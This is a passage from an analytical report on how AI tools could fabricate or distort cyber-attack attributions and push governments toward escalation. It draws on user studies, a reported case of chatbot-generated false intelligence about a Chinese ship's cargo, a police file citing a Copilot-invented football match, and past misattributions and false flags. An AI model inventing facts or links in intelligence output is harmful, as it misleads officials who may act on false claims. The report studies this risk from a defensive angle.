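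Kahn and colleagues give a better example of distrust in the same paper. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own wrong judgement. Distrust of AI tools would protect a government from an invented link to a hacking group, but it could also lead an analyst to dismiss a correct finding that clears the state everyone suspects.

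### Telling fake threat reports from real ones

Security professionals did much worse when they had to judge threat reports by reading them. The first test of this kind was *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), by Ranade, Piplai and colleagues. They further trained GPT-2, an early language model that is very weak by today's standards, on security news, records of software flaws and reports on hacking groups. They gave it the first sentence of a real text and let it write the rest. One of the generated texts described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, as Russian.

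In one paper's experiment, ten professionals with an average of 15 years' experience each labelled 56 texts, half of them fake, as true or fake. They were not allowed to look anything up. Together they accepted fake texts as true in 220 of 280 judgments (79 percent) and real texts in 206 of 280 (74 percent), so they were right 47.5 percent of the time overall. The paper also gives a figure of 36.8 percent, which The CyberWire's *misinformation risk and the security community* repeats, but that figure does not match the paper's own counts.

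Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025) found a similar result in *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*. They asked ten professionals and eleven cybersecurity students to sort 100 short texts, half of them written by a small model that can run on a home computer. The average score was 49.95 percent, and only one of the 21 participants, a student, scored above 60. Participants took 57 percent of the machine-written texts for genuine, compared with 79 percent in the study by Ranade and colleagues, but they also rejected more of the real texts, so they were no better at telling the two apart.

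Both samples are tiny, and the conditions differ from office work in several ways, some of which make errors harder to catch and some easier. An analyst can normally search, and a search for APT41 would show within a minute that the group is Chinese. But the participants knew that some of the texts were fake, and analysts get no such warning about a particular summary.

The test used by Pietrzak and colleagues also differs slightly from the task that matters in attribution, because participants judged whether a person or a machine had written a text rather than whether it was accurate. In an agency that uses AI tools every day, accurate and inaccurate summaries come from the same model in the same style, so style does not help analysts tell them apart. Two large models did well on the test, with Claude Sonnet 4 scoring 85 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 87 percent, but this is only mildly encouraging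 because they may have recognised the small model's style without noticing any false facts. GPT-4o scored 52 percent, about the same as the people.

Participants in the study by Pietrzak and colleagues most often took texts for genuine when they had a personal tone or contained many technical terms and proper names. Long lists made them suspicious. An AI tool that invented a link to a hacking group would normally include such terms and names, because it would cite the group, its malware and its earlier victims. Readers may take this detail as a sign that somebody has done the analysis. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. The article argues this without measuring it, but the argument fits the study's results.

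People experienced in threat intelligence may still be unfamiliar with language models. The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes a group of threat-intelligence professionals whose median rating was 4 out of 5 for experience in their work but 2 out of 5 for familiarity with language models.

### Checking an answer against its source

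An analyst who has the source can check an AI tool's claim against it, and people are much better at catching errors when they do this. How well they do also depends on how the tool presents the evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 American adults checked 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages most relevant to the answer, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

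| What participants could consult | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | about 60% |

The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the paper's average accuracy and acceptance rates. The effect is very large by the standards of psychology. The group with AI explanations was worse at detecting wrong answers than the group with the full article by 1.18 standard deviations, and worse than the group with passages by 1.78.

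Participants did not notice that they were doing worse. All three groups rated their confidence at just over 4 out of 5. The group that saw the explanations rated them no more trustworthy than the other groups rated the passages or the article. But it put more trust in the AI system that had produced the original answers, rating it 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 from the group with the full article. An analyst who asks a second AI tool to confirm the first might likewise trust the first tool more without being better able to tell whether it was right.

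Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. A model told to look for mistakes might have helped more. The people who saw explanations also could not open the article, whereas an analyst usually could.

The groups differed most on answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as its main finding or a list of threats to an animal. The kind of evidence made no significant difference to accuracy for simple facts, such as where a study took place. An attribution is much more like a main finding than a place name, because it combines many pieces of evidence into one judgement.

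Checking claims also takes far longer than generating them. A language model can write a summary with forty factual claims in seconds. The group with the full article took 46 seconds per claim, and at that pace a person would need about half an hour to check all forty. This estimate is based on short news articles written for the general public, with the right article already open. An analyst would have to find the right report first.

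Even people with good reference tools and time to use them let fabrications through. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) examines invented references in scientific papers, which are among the easiest fabrications to check because databases list nearly every real publication. Some still get past authors, reviewers and editors. The paper also describes a more common error that is harder to detect, citing a real reference that does not support the claim. A threat intelligence tool makes the same kind of error when it attaches a real group's name to the wrong attack.

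People can become less likely to check a tool's output when the tool is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has checked fifty summaries and found nothing wrong has little reason to spend half an hour checking the next one, even if it blames a state for an attack.

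### Working under time pressure

The experiment closest to attribution in a crisis used a real dispute over who was responsible for an attack. In April 2017, sarin gas killed at least 86 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States and its allies blamed the Syrian air force, and within days the US fired cruise missiles at a Syrian airfield. Syria, Russia and Iran said a conventional bomb had hit a rebel store of poison gas. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 29 serving German soldiers 50 news articles and 30 minutes to brief a commander on the attack. Fourteen had an AI tool that answered questions and summarised articles, and fifteen had only a keyword search.

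The soldiers with the AI tool scored over six and a half points more than the others on 21 questions worth one to three points each, and their estimates of how likely various explanations were came closer to those of seven experienced analysts. The soldiers with the tool were no more confident in their judgements than those without it, so there was no sign that it had made them overconfident. Nitzl and colleagues found a clear benefit for short factual questions, such as who controlled the town, but no significant benefit for questions that required an argument or on which the sources were ambiguous.

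Two of the questions were trick questions. One asked which other nations had joined the American strike, and the other asked what signs there were of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. The right answers were "none" and "nothing", but the tool answered both wrongly because it always found a passage that looked like an answer. An analyst could run into the same problem by asking which group carried out a new attack before any report contains the answer. The paper does not report how many soldiers repeated the tool's mistakes.

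The experienced analysts had no AI tool or time limit and took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average. They did better than the tool on the two trap questions. Their overall advantage over the soldiers is harder to judge, because Nitzl and colleagues used the analysts' answers to decide what was correct. The analysts were also more confident than the soldiers (2.38 versus 2.02 on a three-point scale).

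All the soldiers had the same time limit, so this does not show how much harm the limit did. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment does not isolate the effect of time either. In its harder rounds, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice, but those rounds both shortened the time and hid more of the aircraft, so either change could have caused the increase.

Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, studied financial analysts in their real jobs after the data company FactSet launched an AI platform in 2023. Reports by analysts who adopted it used 40 percent more distinct sources and covered 34 percent more topics, but their forecast errors rose by 59 percent. The problem was worst when the analysts had a heavy mental load. Xue and colleagues think the analysts struggled to combine so much information. If so, an AI tool could make an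 attribution worse even when everything it outputs is true, and this risk may be greater in a crisis, when analysts have a heavy mental load.

### How far the subjects resemble analysts in a crisis

Few of the people in these experiments were serving intelligence analysts. The cadets were students, the soldiers who used the AI tool were aged 20 to 33 and came from a master's programme in intelligence, and the people who checked answers about endangered animals came from an online recruitment site. None of them faced a real crisis or any serious consequence for being wrong. In a real crisis, analysts might check more carefully because the stakes are higher, or less carefully because their superiors want an answer at once.

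The participants also worked alone, whereas a government attribution normally passes through colleagues and managers before it reaches a leader. A second reviewer who went back to the evidence could catch what the first one missed. A reviewer who saw only the finished text would be in much the same position as the professionals who could not tell fake threat reports from real ones.

Researchers can recruit larger groups of professionals for this kind of study. Christopher Whyte recruited almost 700 emergency-management and homeland-security professionals from four countries for a simulated crisis involving a foreign government, according to the VCU Wilder School, the public-affairs school where he teaches. A simulation of that size in which the AI tool blamed the wrong state would give a far better estimate of how often professionals miss such an error.

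Most of the experiments also test only one kind of error, in which a person accepts something false from the AI. Kahn and colleagues say their design could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system did not alert them. In attribution, a tool's summary might leave out the one report that points to a different culprit. The analyst would have no false sentence to check, and would find the omission only by reading the reports the summary was meant to replace.

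## AI fabrications that reached officials

Unlike the participants in those experiments, an American military analyst in the spring of 2026 had a commander waiting to act on the analyst's answers. During the war between the United States and Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 18, 2026). The claim was false and came from an AI chatbot. The case did not involve a cyber attack, but it is the closest known example of an AI error passing through an analyst and nearly leading to a military confrontation.

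### The Chinese ship

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, retells CNN's account of an analyst at US Special Operations Command who asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest (cargo list). The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

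Commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to stop and board the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's role and called the operation off.

CNN did not name its sources, and some parts of its story have more sources than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) includes a long extract that makes it possible to tell these parts apart.

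| Claim | Who told CNN |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and one other source |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |

Other outlets repeated the story within days, but Schuler, The Maritime Executive and the news agency AFP all credit CNN. Treating their accounts as confirmation would be circular reporting, because the story rests on one investigation and four people whose motives nobody outside CNN can judge.

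The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying and did not report where it was bound. The Maritime Executive writes that the ship continued its voyage, but gives no source.

Without knowing the cargo, an outsider can't tell what kind of error the chatbot made. If the manifest listed industrial valves, which have both civilian and nuclear uses, the chatbot would have read too much into a real entry, much as the models in Qian's tests attached real names to the wrong attack. If the manifest listed only furniture, the chatbot would have invented the components. An analyst who checked the manifest would spot invented components at once, but might need an expert to judge the valves.

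The tool is also unknown. CNN could not establish whether it was a commercial product or a government system, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026). People familiar with the military's AI systems thought it was probably a commercial model under another name, according to *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (环球时报, 2026), in the Chinese-language edition of the same newspaper, the Global Times. If the model was old, a newer one might have read the manifest correctly, and the case would be weaker evidence about the tools that agencies are buying now.

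### Which checks failed and which one worked

The error passed through most of the five steps that lead from a false claim to a wider conflict. The chatbot produced the claim, and the analyst passed it on. Automation bias could plausibly explain why the analyst did not catch it, but no public account describes what the analyst thought, how much time they had or whether they had been trained to check such output. The analyst had intelligence about the manifest, so the error was probably easiest to catch at this step.

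The report's appearance seems to have helped it get through the third step. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. The second use of AI may therefore have done as much harm as the first. Somebody would have asked where a chatbot's answer came from if it had been pasted into an email, but in the standard layout it looked like the work of an analyst who had weighed the evidence. Commanders had no obvious reason to treat it differently from the other reports they received.

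The people who acted on the report may also have been far from the person who wrote it. Three US senators later attributed the report to Special Operations Command Pacific, while Central Command is responsible for American forces in the Middle East. If the senators are right, the officers planning the boarding could not easily have questioned the analyst in person.

Commanders then believed the report enough to launch aircraft, so the error reached at least part of the fourth step. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the president or the defence secretary knew of the planned boarding, and commanders can prepare an operation before their government has decided to confront China. The claim also fitted what officers in the middle of a war with Iran might expect to hear, since a shipment of nuclear components from China would have been alarming but not absurd.

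The fifth step, a Chinese response, never came. The source who told CNN that the report "almost started a war" was giving an opinion about what China would have done. The Maritime Executive expected a boarding to cause a serious diplomatic incident, a more cautious prediction that is easier to defend. In a similar case in 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in the Saudi port of Dammam and found none of the chemicals. China protested angrily, but the dispute remained diplomatic. An armed boarding at sea during a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection in port, particularly if anyone had fired.

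A late review of the report caught the error. CNN did not report what prompted that review, which is the most important gap in its account. If officers always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, a normal safeguard worked, though late. But if one officer happened to find the report odd, the outcome depended on luck, and the next fabrication might get through. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before. Without details of those errors, nobody can work out how often the review succeeds. Any count of AI errors would also miss the fabrications that nobody caught, because officials would still believe them.

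### Responses in Washington and Beijing

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, and Central Command did not immediately respond when asked about the report, so the story has been neither confirmed nor denied.

On September 21 three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for an investigation into the ship incident and an American strike on Minab in Iran. The strike reportedly involved outdated data rather than a fabrication. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) describes their letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The senators, who all hold leading positions on committees that oversee intelligence or defence, asked both officials to give inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government departments, unrestricted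 access to examine the two cases. They also asked whether other significant failures in AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed, and requested that more of the findings be made public.

The senators argued that no intelligence report should go out with AI-generated errors, least of all one that might prompt military action against "a nuclear-armed adversary". They blamed the errors partly on a policy of adopting AI quickly and treating rules as obstacles. Hegseth had announced an AI strategy in January that promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". The letter cites public reports, and IANS points out that the material the senators released does not establish the facts, so the letter is not independent evidence that the incident happened. Warner, Reed and Coons may know more from classified briefings, but they did not claim to.

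*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a later audit that gives some idea of how much attention the Pentagon had paid to such risks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published the study in October. The Pentagon office responsible for the safe and reliable use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

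These vacancies probably did not cause the ship incident, since an office of ten would not have been reading individual intelligence reports. But they may help explain why nobody had set a common rule for checking such reports. Schuler, citing CNN, writes that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the systems produce. An officer who receives a report from another command therefore can't assume that its author checked AI output in any particular way.

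In China, the Global Times quoted academics and industry figures but no government official. Shen Yi, who directs a cyberspace governance institute at Fudan University, said that China and the United States need mechanisms to stop technical failures from becoming security crises, and that these would not require either side to share algorithms or military models. The Communist Party owns the newspaper, so the choice of experts may indicate the line Beijing preferred. If so, that line was mild, though it would presumably have been different if a Chinese crew had been held at gunpoint.

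The Chinese-language article also reports that some social media users thought the US military was blaming AI for old weaknesses in its own analysis. They cited the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion and the American bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. They have a point, since analysts made grave mistakes long before chatbots, and in this case a person chose to trust the output and send it on. But the chatbot supplied a specific false claim that the analyst might never have thought of, and AI formatting then made it presentable with very little work. A person who had to build the case by hand would have had more chances to notice that the manifest did not support it.

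### What carries over to a cyber attack

An analyst investigating a cyber attack could easily repeat what happened here. Such an analyst works with the same mix of public reports and intercepted communications, and has the same reasons to ask a chatbot to combine them. The finished report would have the same reassuring format. A government in a crisis would also already have a rival in mind, as the American officers presumably did.

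The greatest difference is that a claim about a ship's cargo is easier to check than a claim about who wrote a piece of malware. Officials can compare the cargo claim with the manifest, ask the port where the ship loaded, photograph the deck from the air or look inside when the ship docks, as inspectors did with the *Yinhe*. Even a mistaken boarding would have revealed the truth within hours, and the United States could then have apologised. No physical inspection can show who wrote malware, so a government that retaliated over an invented link to a hacking group might never learn that it had been wrong.

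However, inspection only helps if it happens before anyone acts. Iraq's weapons programmes were also physical, and United Nations inspectors were in the country until shortly before the invasion. The American officers could check their report quickly, and once they knew that a chatbot had misread the cargo, they had no other reason to board. In a cyber attack, the damage is real whoever caused it. If a reviewer removes a false link, the government still has to find out who wrecked the port, and its leaders will be under pressure to name a culprit even without one.

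The chatbot's error also differs from a false attribution because it concerned what the ship carried, and everybody knew that the ship was Chinese. A false attribution would be wrong about who acted, so it could bring in a state with no connection to the incident.

Other differences make the cyber case safer. The decision to board had to come quickly because the ship was moving, and the forces to do it were already in the region. Public attribution of a cyberattack is usually slow and often involves several agencies, so more people would have more time to catch a fabrication. This protection would largely disappear if leaders had authorised a military command to strike back at hackers on its own judgement.

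The officials in the successful review seem to have become suspicious partly because they discovered that the analyst had used AI. That clue may not remain useful. In an organisation where AI helps to write nearly every report, knowing that an analyst had used it would not help a reviewer spot the error, and only a comparison with the original evidence would expose it.

### A football match that never took place

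A British police case shows that an AI fabrication can go uncorrected even when a web search could disprove it. In October 2025, a safety committee in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa the following month. The committee acted on advice from West Midlands Police, whose intelligence file mentioned an earlier match, invented by AI, between Maccabi and the London club West Ham United.

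Neither the force nor the committee caught the mistake before the ban. It emerged only later, when politicians and journalists examined the evidence behind the decision. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to the MPs to correct this, explaining that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

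Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the affair that month for the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood. He concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias, looking for evidence to support a ban instead of following the evidence it had. He also found inaccuracies that did not come from AI, including exaggerated claims about the violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024. Mahmood said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired within days.

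The invented match probably did not decide the matter, since the police relied mainly on what they believed had happened in Amsterdam. It added a detail to a case the force already wanted to make, and people rarely check such details closely. An invented link to a hacking group could likewise be added to the evidence attributing an attack to a state that everyone already suspects, and removing it later might not change anyone's mind.

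Guildford, the head of the force, did not know where the claim had come from, and weeks after the match he gave Parliament wrong answers about it, apparently in good faith. The American officials traced their error to the analyst's use of a chatbot before the boarding. During a cyber crisis, a minister who asks whether a finding came from an AI tool could get a sincere "no" from an official who does not know that someone several offices away used one.

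### No known case in cyber attribution

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a government accepting a link that an AI tool invented between a cyber attack and a state. The ship and football match cases show only that AI errors can get past analysts and reach people with the power to act.

The lack of a known case is some reassurance about public accusations, because other governments, security firms and the accused state all have reasons to look for errors in them. It is much weaker evidence about what happens in private. The ship incident became public only because people who knew about it spoke to reporters months later, and the football match only because a ban on fans caused a political row. If an agency caught an invented link in a classified draft, the error would normally stay secret. If the agency missed it, the attribution would look like any other, and outsiders would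 have to discover that the government had blamed the wrong party, and then that an AI tool was the reason.

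## Cyber incidents blamed on the wrong party

Officials, journalists and security firms blamed the wrong parties for cyber incidents long before they had language models. Their mistakes give some idea of how readily people believe a wrong attribution, how long the belief lasts and what ends it. In the best-known cases from 1998, 2011 and 2016, investigators misread genuine traces, while in 2015 and 2018 attackers planted false ones.

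### Genuine traces, wrong conclusions

In February 1998, intruders broke into unclassified computers at American military bases while the United States was preparing for a possible war with Iraq. Iraq had kept United Nations weapons inspectors out of several sites, and the United States had sent about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf. Investigators of the break-ins, which became known as SOLAR SUNRISE, found that the intruders had passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023).

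The intrusions also looked like the work of a government. The FBI knew of at least eleven compromised military systems by February 25, and John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called the attack the most organised and systematic that the Pentagon had seen. The intruders did not get into classified systems, but George Tenet, the CIA director, later told the Senate that they had reached the logistics, administration and accounting systems that the military needed to deploy its forces. An Iraqi government hoping to delay an American attack might well have chosen the same targets.

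The culprits were two 16-year-olds in California and an older teenager in Israel who guided them. According to an FBI record at the National Security Archive, agents intercepted data under a court order, used that data to get a search warrant, and searched the two California boys' homes on February 25. Both boys confessed and told the agents about the Israeli.

By then officials had doubted the Iraqi explanation for some time. *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998) quotes Hamre as saying that after about a week they believed it was "probably hackers" but could not be sure because of the overseas connection. The Pentagon set up a crisis team and worked in 24-hour shifts to monitor and clean its systems. The Archive's account mentions no plan to retaliate against Iraq for the intrusions. Even so, Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, reached an agreement with Iraq on inspections only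 on February 23, two days before the searches. If he had failed, American bombing could have begun before anyone could rule Iraq out as the source of the intrusions.

A much weaker clue led to a false report in Illinois in 2011. On November 8 an employee of the Curran-Gardner water district, in Springfield, noticed a problem, and a pump failed. A computer contractor examined the control system and found a login from a Russian internet address five months earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Sorry Vladimir, our bad* recounts that the contractor told the Environmental Protection Agency, and officials passed the information on. By November 10 the state's fusion centre, an office where police and intelligence agencies pool information, had issued a report that hackers with a Russian address had burned out the pump. Joe Weiss, who runs a firm that secures industrial control systems, summarised the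 report on his blog and read parts of it to KrebsOnSecurity (2011). The national press then covered the story.

Jim Mimlitz, whose company had helped set up the control system, had logged in on his mobile phone to do some troubleshooting while on holiday in Russia. The Associated Press (2011) reported that investigators assumed a hacker had stolen his password and did not phone him to ask. Mimlitz said he could have cleared the matter up quickly.

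The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security then did their own analysis. By November 28, they had found no evidence of an intrusion, according to The Washington Times (2011). In a statement quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, the department's emergency team for industrial systems said that it had found no malicious traffic from Russia and that the fusion centre had relied on "raw, unconfirmed data".

The mistake lasted less than three weeks in public, but it spread further inside government. According to Reason's *DHS Spread False Report of Hacking of Water Pump*, a Senate subcommittee later found that Homeland Security's intelligence office had repeated the false account in a report to Congress and the intelligence agencies. At the time, the department was publicly criticising the fusion centre for the same claim. Through this circular reporting, a reader at another agency could have received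 one state and one federal report that both relied on a single line in a log.

On December 29, 2016, the Department of Homeland Security sent American utilities a list of indicators from a Russian hacking operation that the government called Grizzly Steppe. Staff at Burlington Electric in Vermont loaded the list into their scanning software, the utility's manager told Fortune (2017). The next morning an employee opened Yahoo's website to check email, and the software flagged an internet address that matched one on the list. The staff took the laptop off the network and alerted the authorities.

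That evening the *Washington Post* published a story about a Russian hacking operation that had reached the electric grid. The story came from a leak by at least one Homeland Security official, according to slides from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Before the utility corrected the story, Vermont's governor, Peter Shumlin, called Vladimir Putin "one of the world's leading thugs" and accused him of attempting to hack the grid. Techdirt's *Washington Post Falsely Claims Russia Hacked Vermont Utility Because OMG Russians* (2017) reproduces his statement. The utility's main correction was that the laptop had no connection to the systems that control the grid (Connecticut Public, 2017).

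By Monday evening the *Post* had published a second story that traced the alert to the employee's visit to Yahoo. According to Snopes, officials had told the utility that traffic with the same address occurred elsewhere in the country and was not always malicious. Investigators did find malware on the laptop, but according to an earlier Fortune article it was Neutrino, a common program that spreads through online ads and probably had nothing to do with the Russian operation. The SANS Institute's slides mention about half a dozen utilities that had checked their networks against the same list. Since millions of people use Yahoo's mail servers, any of those utilities could have had the same alert.

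Both stories began with an accurate observation that people then explained wrongly. Somebody had logged in to the Illinois pump from Russia, and a laptop in Vermont had contacted an address on the government's list. An AI tool could have summarised the Burlington alert as "traffic matching indicators of a Russian operation", and a reviewer who compared that summary with the scanner's output would have found it correct. The mistake was assuming that only Russian hackers used the address.

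### False flags

In April 2015 hackers forced several channels of the French television network TV5Monde off the air and took over its social media accounts. A group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate, a name that refers to Islamic State, claimed responsibility. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde* classifies the attack as a false flag that convinced the French authorities that terrorists were behind it.

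About two months later, in June, a French judicial source said that the Islamist theory was no longer the main lead, as The Moscow Times (2015) reported. FireEye, an American security firm, had noticed that a Cyber Caliphate website about the attack used the same block of internet addresses and name server (a computer that directs traffic to websites) as the Russian group APT28. French investigators also found that somebody had typed the attack's code on a Cyrillic keyboard during office hours in Moscow and St Petersburg, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russia Pegged for ‘Cyber Caliphate’ Attack on TV5Monde*. The shared servers were probably the better evidence, since language and working hours are easy to fake.

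The security firm Trend Micro listed three explanations that fitted what it knew at the time, according to The Social Media Monthly's *TV5 Monde, Russia and the CyberCaliphate*:

- APT28 and some unrelated activists had broken into the network separately.
- APT28 had passed information to Islamist hackers, which seemed very unlikely because the group had been spying on Islamists.
- APT28 had done everything and posed as the Cyber Caliphate, although such a conspicuous attack would have been out of character.

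None of these three fitted well, and an accurate summary in June 2015 would have had to include them all. A short AI summary could easily have dropped two. The French government publicly attributed the attack to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, only on April 29, 2025, in the Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025). The attackers had framed a group that France was already bombing in Iraq, so the early mistake could have intensified an existing conflict but could hardly have started a new one.

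The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics used a more technical forgery, which pointed to a state. On the day of the opening ceremony in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a wiper now called Olympic Destroyer hit the organisers' systems. Several firms saw similarities to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Olympic Destroyer deleted files by filling them with zeroes in 4,096-byte blocks, as did a wiper from Bluenoroff, a branch of Lazarus. Analysts at Kaspersky considered this a weak link, because two programmers could easily write such code independently.

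Researchers found a much stronger clue in the wiper's Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools add to the files they build. It lists the tools used, their versions, and how many components each produced. Unrelated programs rarely have identical records. The record in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from a Bluenoroff program, which suggested that the same people had built both on the same system.

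According to Securelist, the analysts decoded the record and compared it with the wiper, the program it was supposed to describe. The record was typical of a program built with Visual Studio 6, a set of tools from 1998. But the wiper referred to a Windows component that did not exist when those tools came out, and it contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. The analysts then built the same code with the 2010 version. The new record listed 58 components in C and 14 in C++, while the one in the wiper listed 11 and 3. The wiper's record did not fit the wiper at all but fitted the Bluenoroff program perfectly, so somebody must have copied it from there.

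Another version of the wiper supported this conclusion. Somebody in France uploaded it to a public malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. If its timestamp is accurate, this version was made less than two hours after the attack on the hotels in Pyeongchang. It lacked a one-hour delay before shutting computers down, and its Rich header was genuine. Kaspersky's analysts think the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to forge the header.

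Kaspersky published two different accounts of how close it came to being fooled. Its analysts wrote on Securelist that the match, which they found on February 13, had felt like a false flag from the beginning. According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag*, the match and other similarities first led them to a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible. They reconsidered because the attackers' motives and the evidence from an affected site in South Korea did not fit that conclusion. If the second account is right, the forgery deceived experts for a time, and the evidence that made them reconsider came from outside the file.

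Exposing the forgery did not identify the attackers. SecurityWeek reported that Kaspersky saw signs of APT28, while another firm, Intezer, found links to China through reused code. Within about a month of the attack, specialists had considered three countries. In October 2020, the United States indicted six officers from a different GRU unit than APT28's, the one behind Sandworm, for attacks including this one and NotPetya.

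An AI tool might have been as vulnerable to this forgery as a person, since the match with Bluenoroff was real. If an AI tool invents a link, however, nobody has altered the malware to support it, so an analyst who opens the file will find no matching record and should reject the claim. But the analyst needs to have the file and know which feature is supposed to match. A vaguer claim, such as that the wiper "resembles earlier North Korean tools", gives the analyst nothing definite to test.

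### The attack on Poland's energy system

Investigators disagreed about which Russian group attacked Poland's energy system in December 2025. On December 29, the attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Their data-wiping malware had limited success, and no customers lost heat or power.

ESET, a security firm whose software had blocked one of the wipers, attributed that wiper to Sandworm with medium confidence. Like a program Sandworm had used in Ukraine, the wiper skipped certain folders and treated large and small files differently. The attackers had also spread it through a Windows administration feature that Sandworm often uses, and ESET knew of no other group that had recently used wipers in the European Union. One reason for doubt was that Sandworm had usually operated in Poland covertly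 or disguised its attacks as extortion. According to The Hacker News (2026), Dragos, an industrial security firm, also made an attribution that differed from the Polish investigators' and held it with moderate confidence.

Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, gave more weight to the servers and routers that the attackers had used. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) found that communication between these devices largely matched what Cisco and the FBI had described for a different group, Static Tundra. Researchers link that group to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. CERT Polska saw some resemblance between the wiper and Sandworm's tools but considered it too slight for an attribution. Its own attribution also had a weakness, because nobody had publicly tied Static Tundra to a destructive attack before.

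Both findings could be partly right. ESET attributed only the wiper and had no information about how the attackers got in. It suggested that another group might have done the early work, as in Ukraine in 2025, when a group called UAC-0099 broke into targets and then handed them to Sandworm. CERT Polska said it could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part.

In July 2026 the British government and the European Union formally blamed Center 16. Neither the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* nor the EEAS's *Statement by the High Representative on behalf of the European Union* gives the evidence for this finding, so outsiders cannot tell whether it rests on secret intelligence or largely on CERT Polska's analysis. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reports that the Kremlin has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber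 operations. Such denials do little to help investigators, who would expect them from a guilty or an innocent government.

The dispute mattered less to the risk of escalation than it might seem, because both candidate groups belong to Russian intelligence services and the British sanctions that accompanied the announcement also covered senior GRU officers, for other activities. The governments also had time to consider their response. Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk met security chiefs in mid-January and promised additional safeguards, including a new cyber security law, according to the Polish government's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure* (2026).

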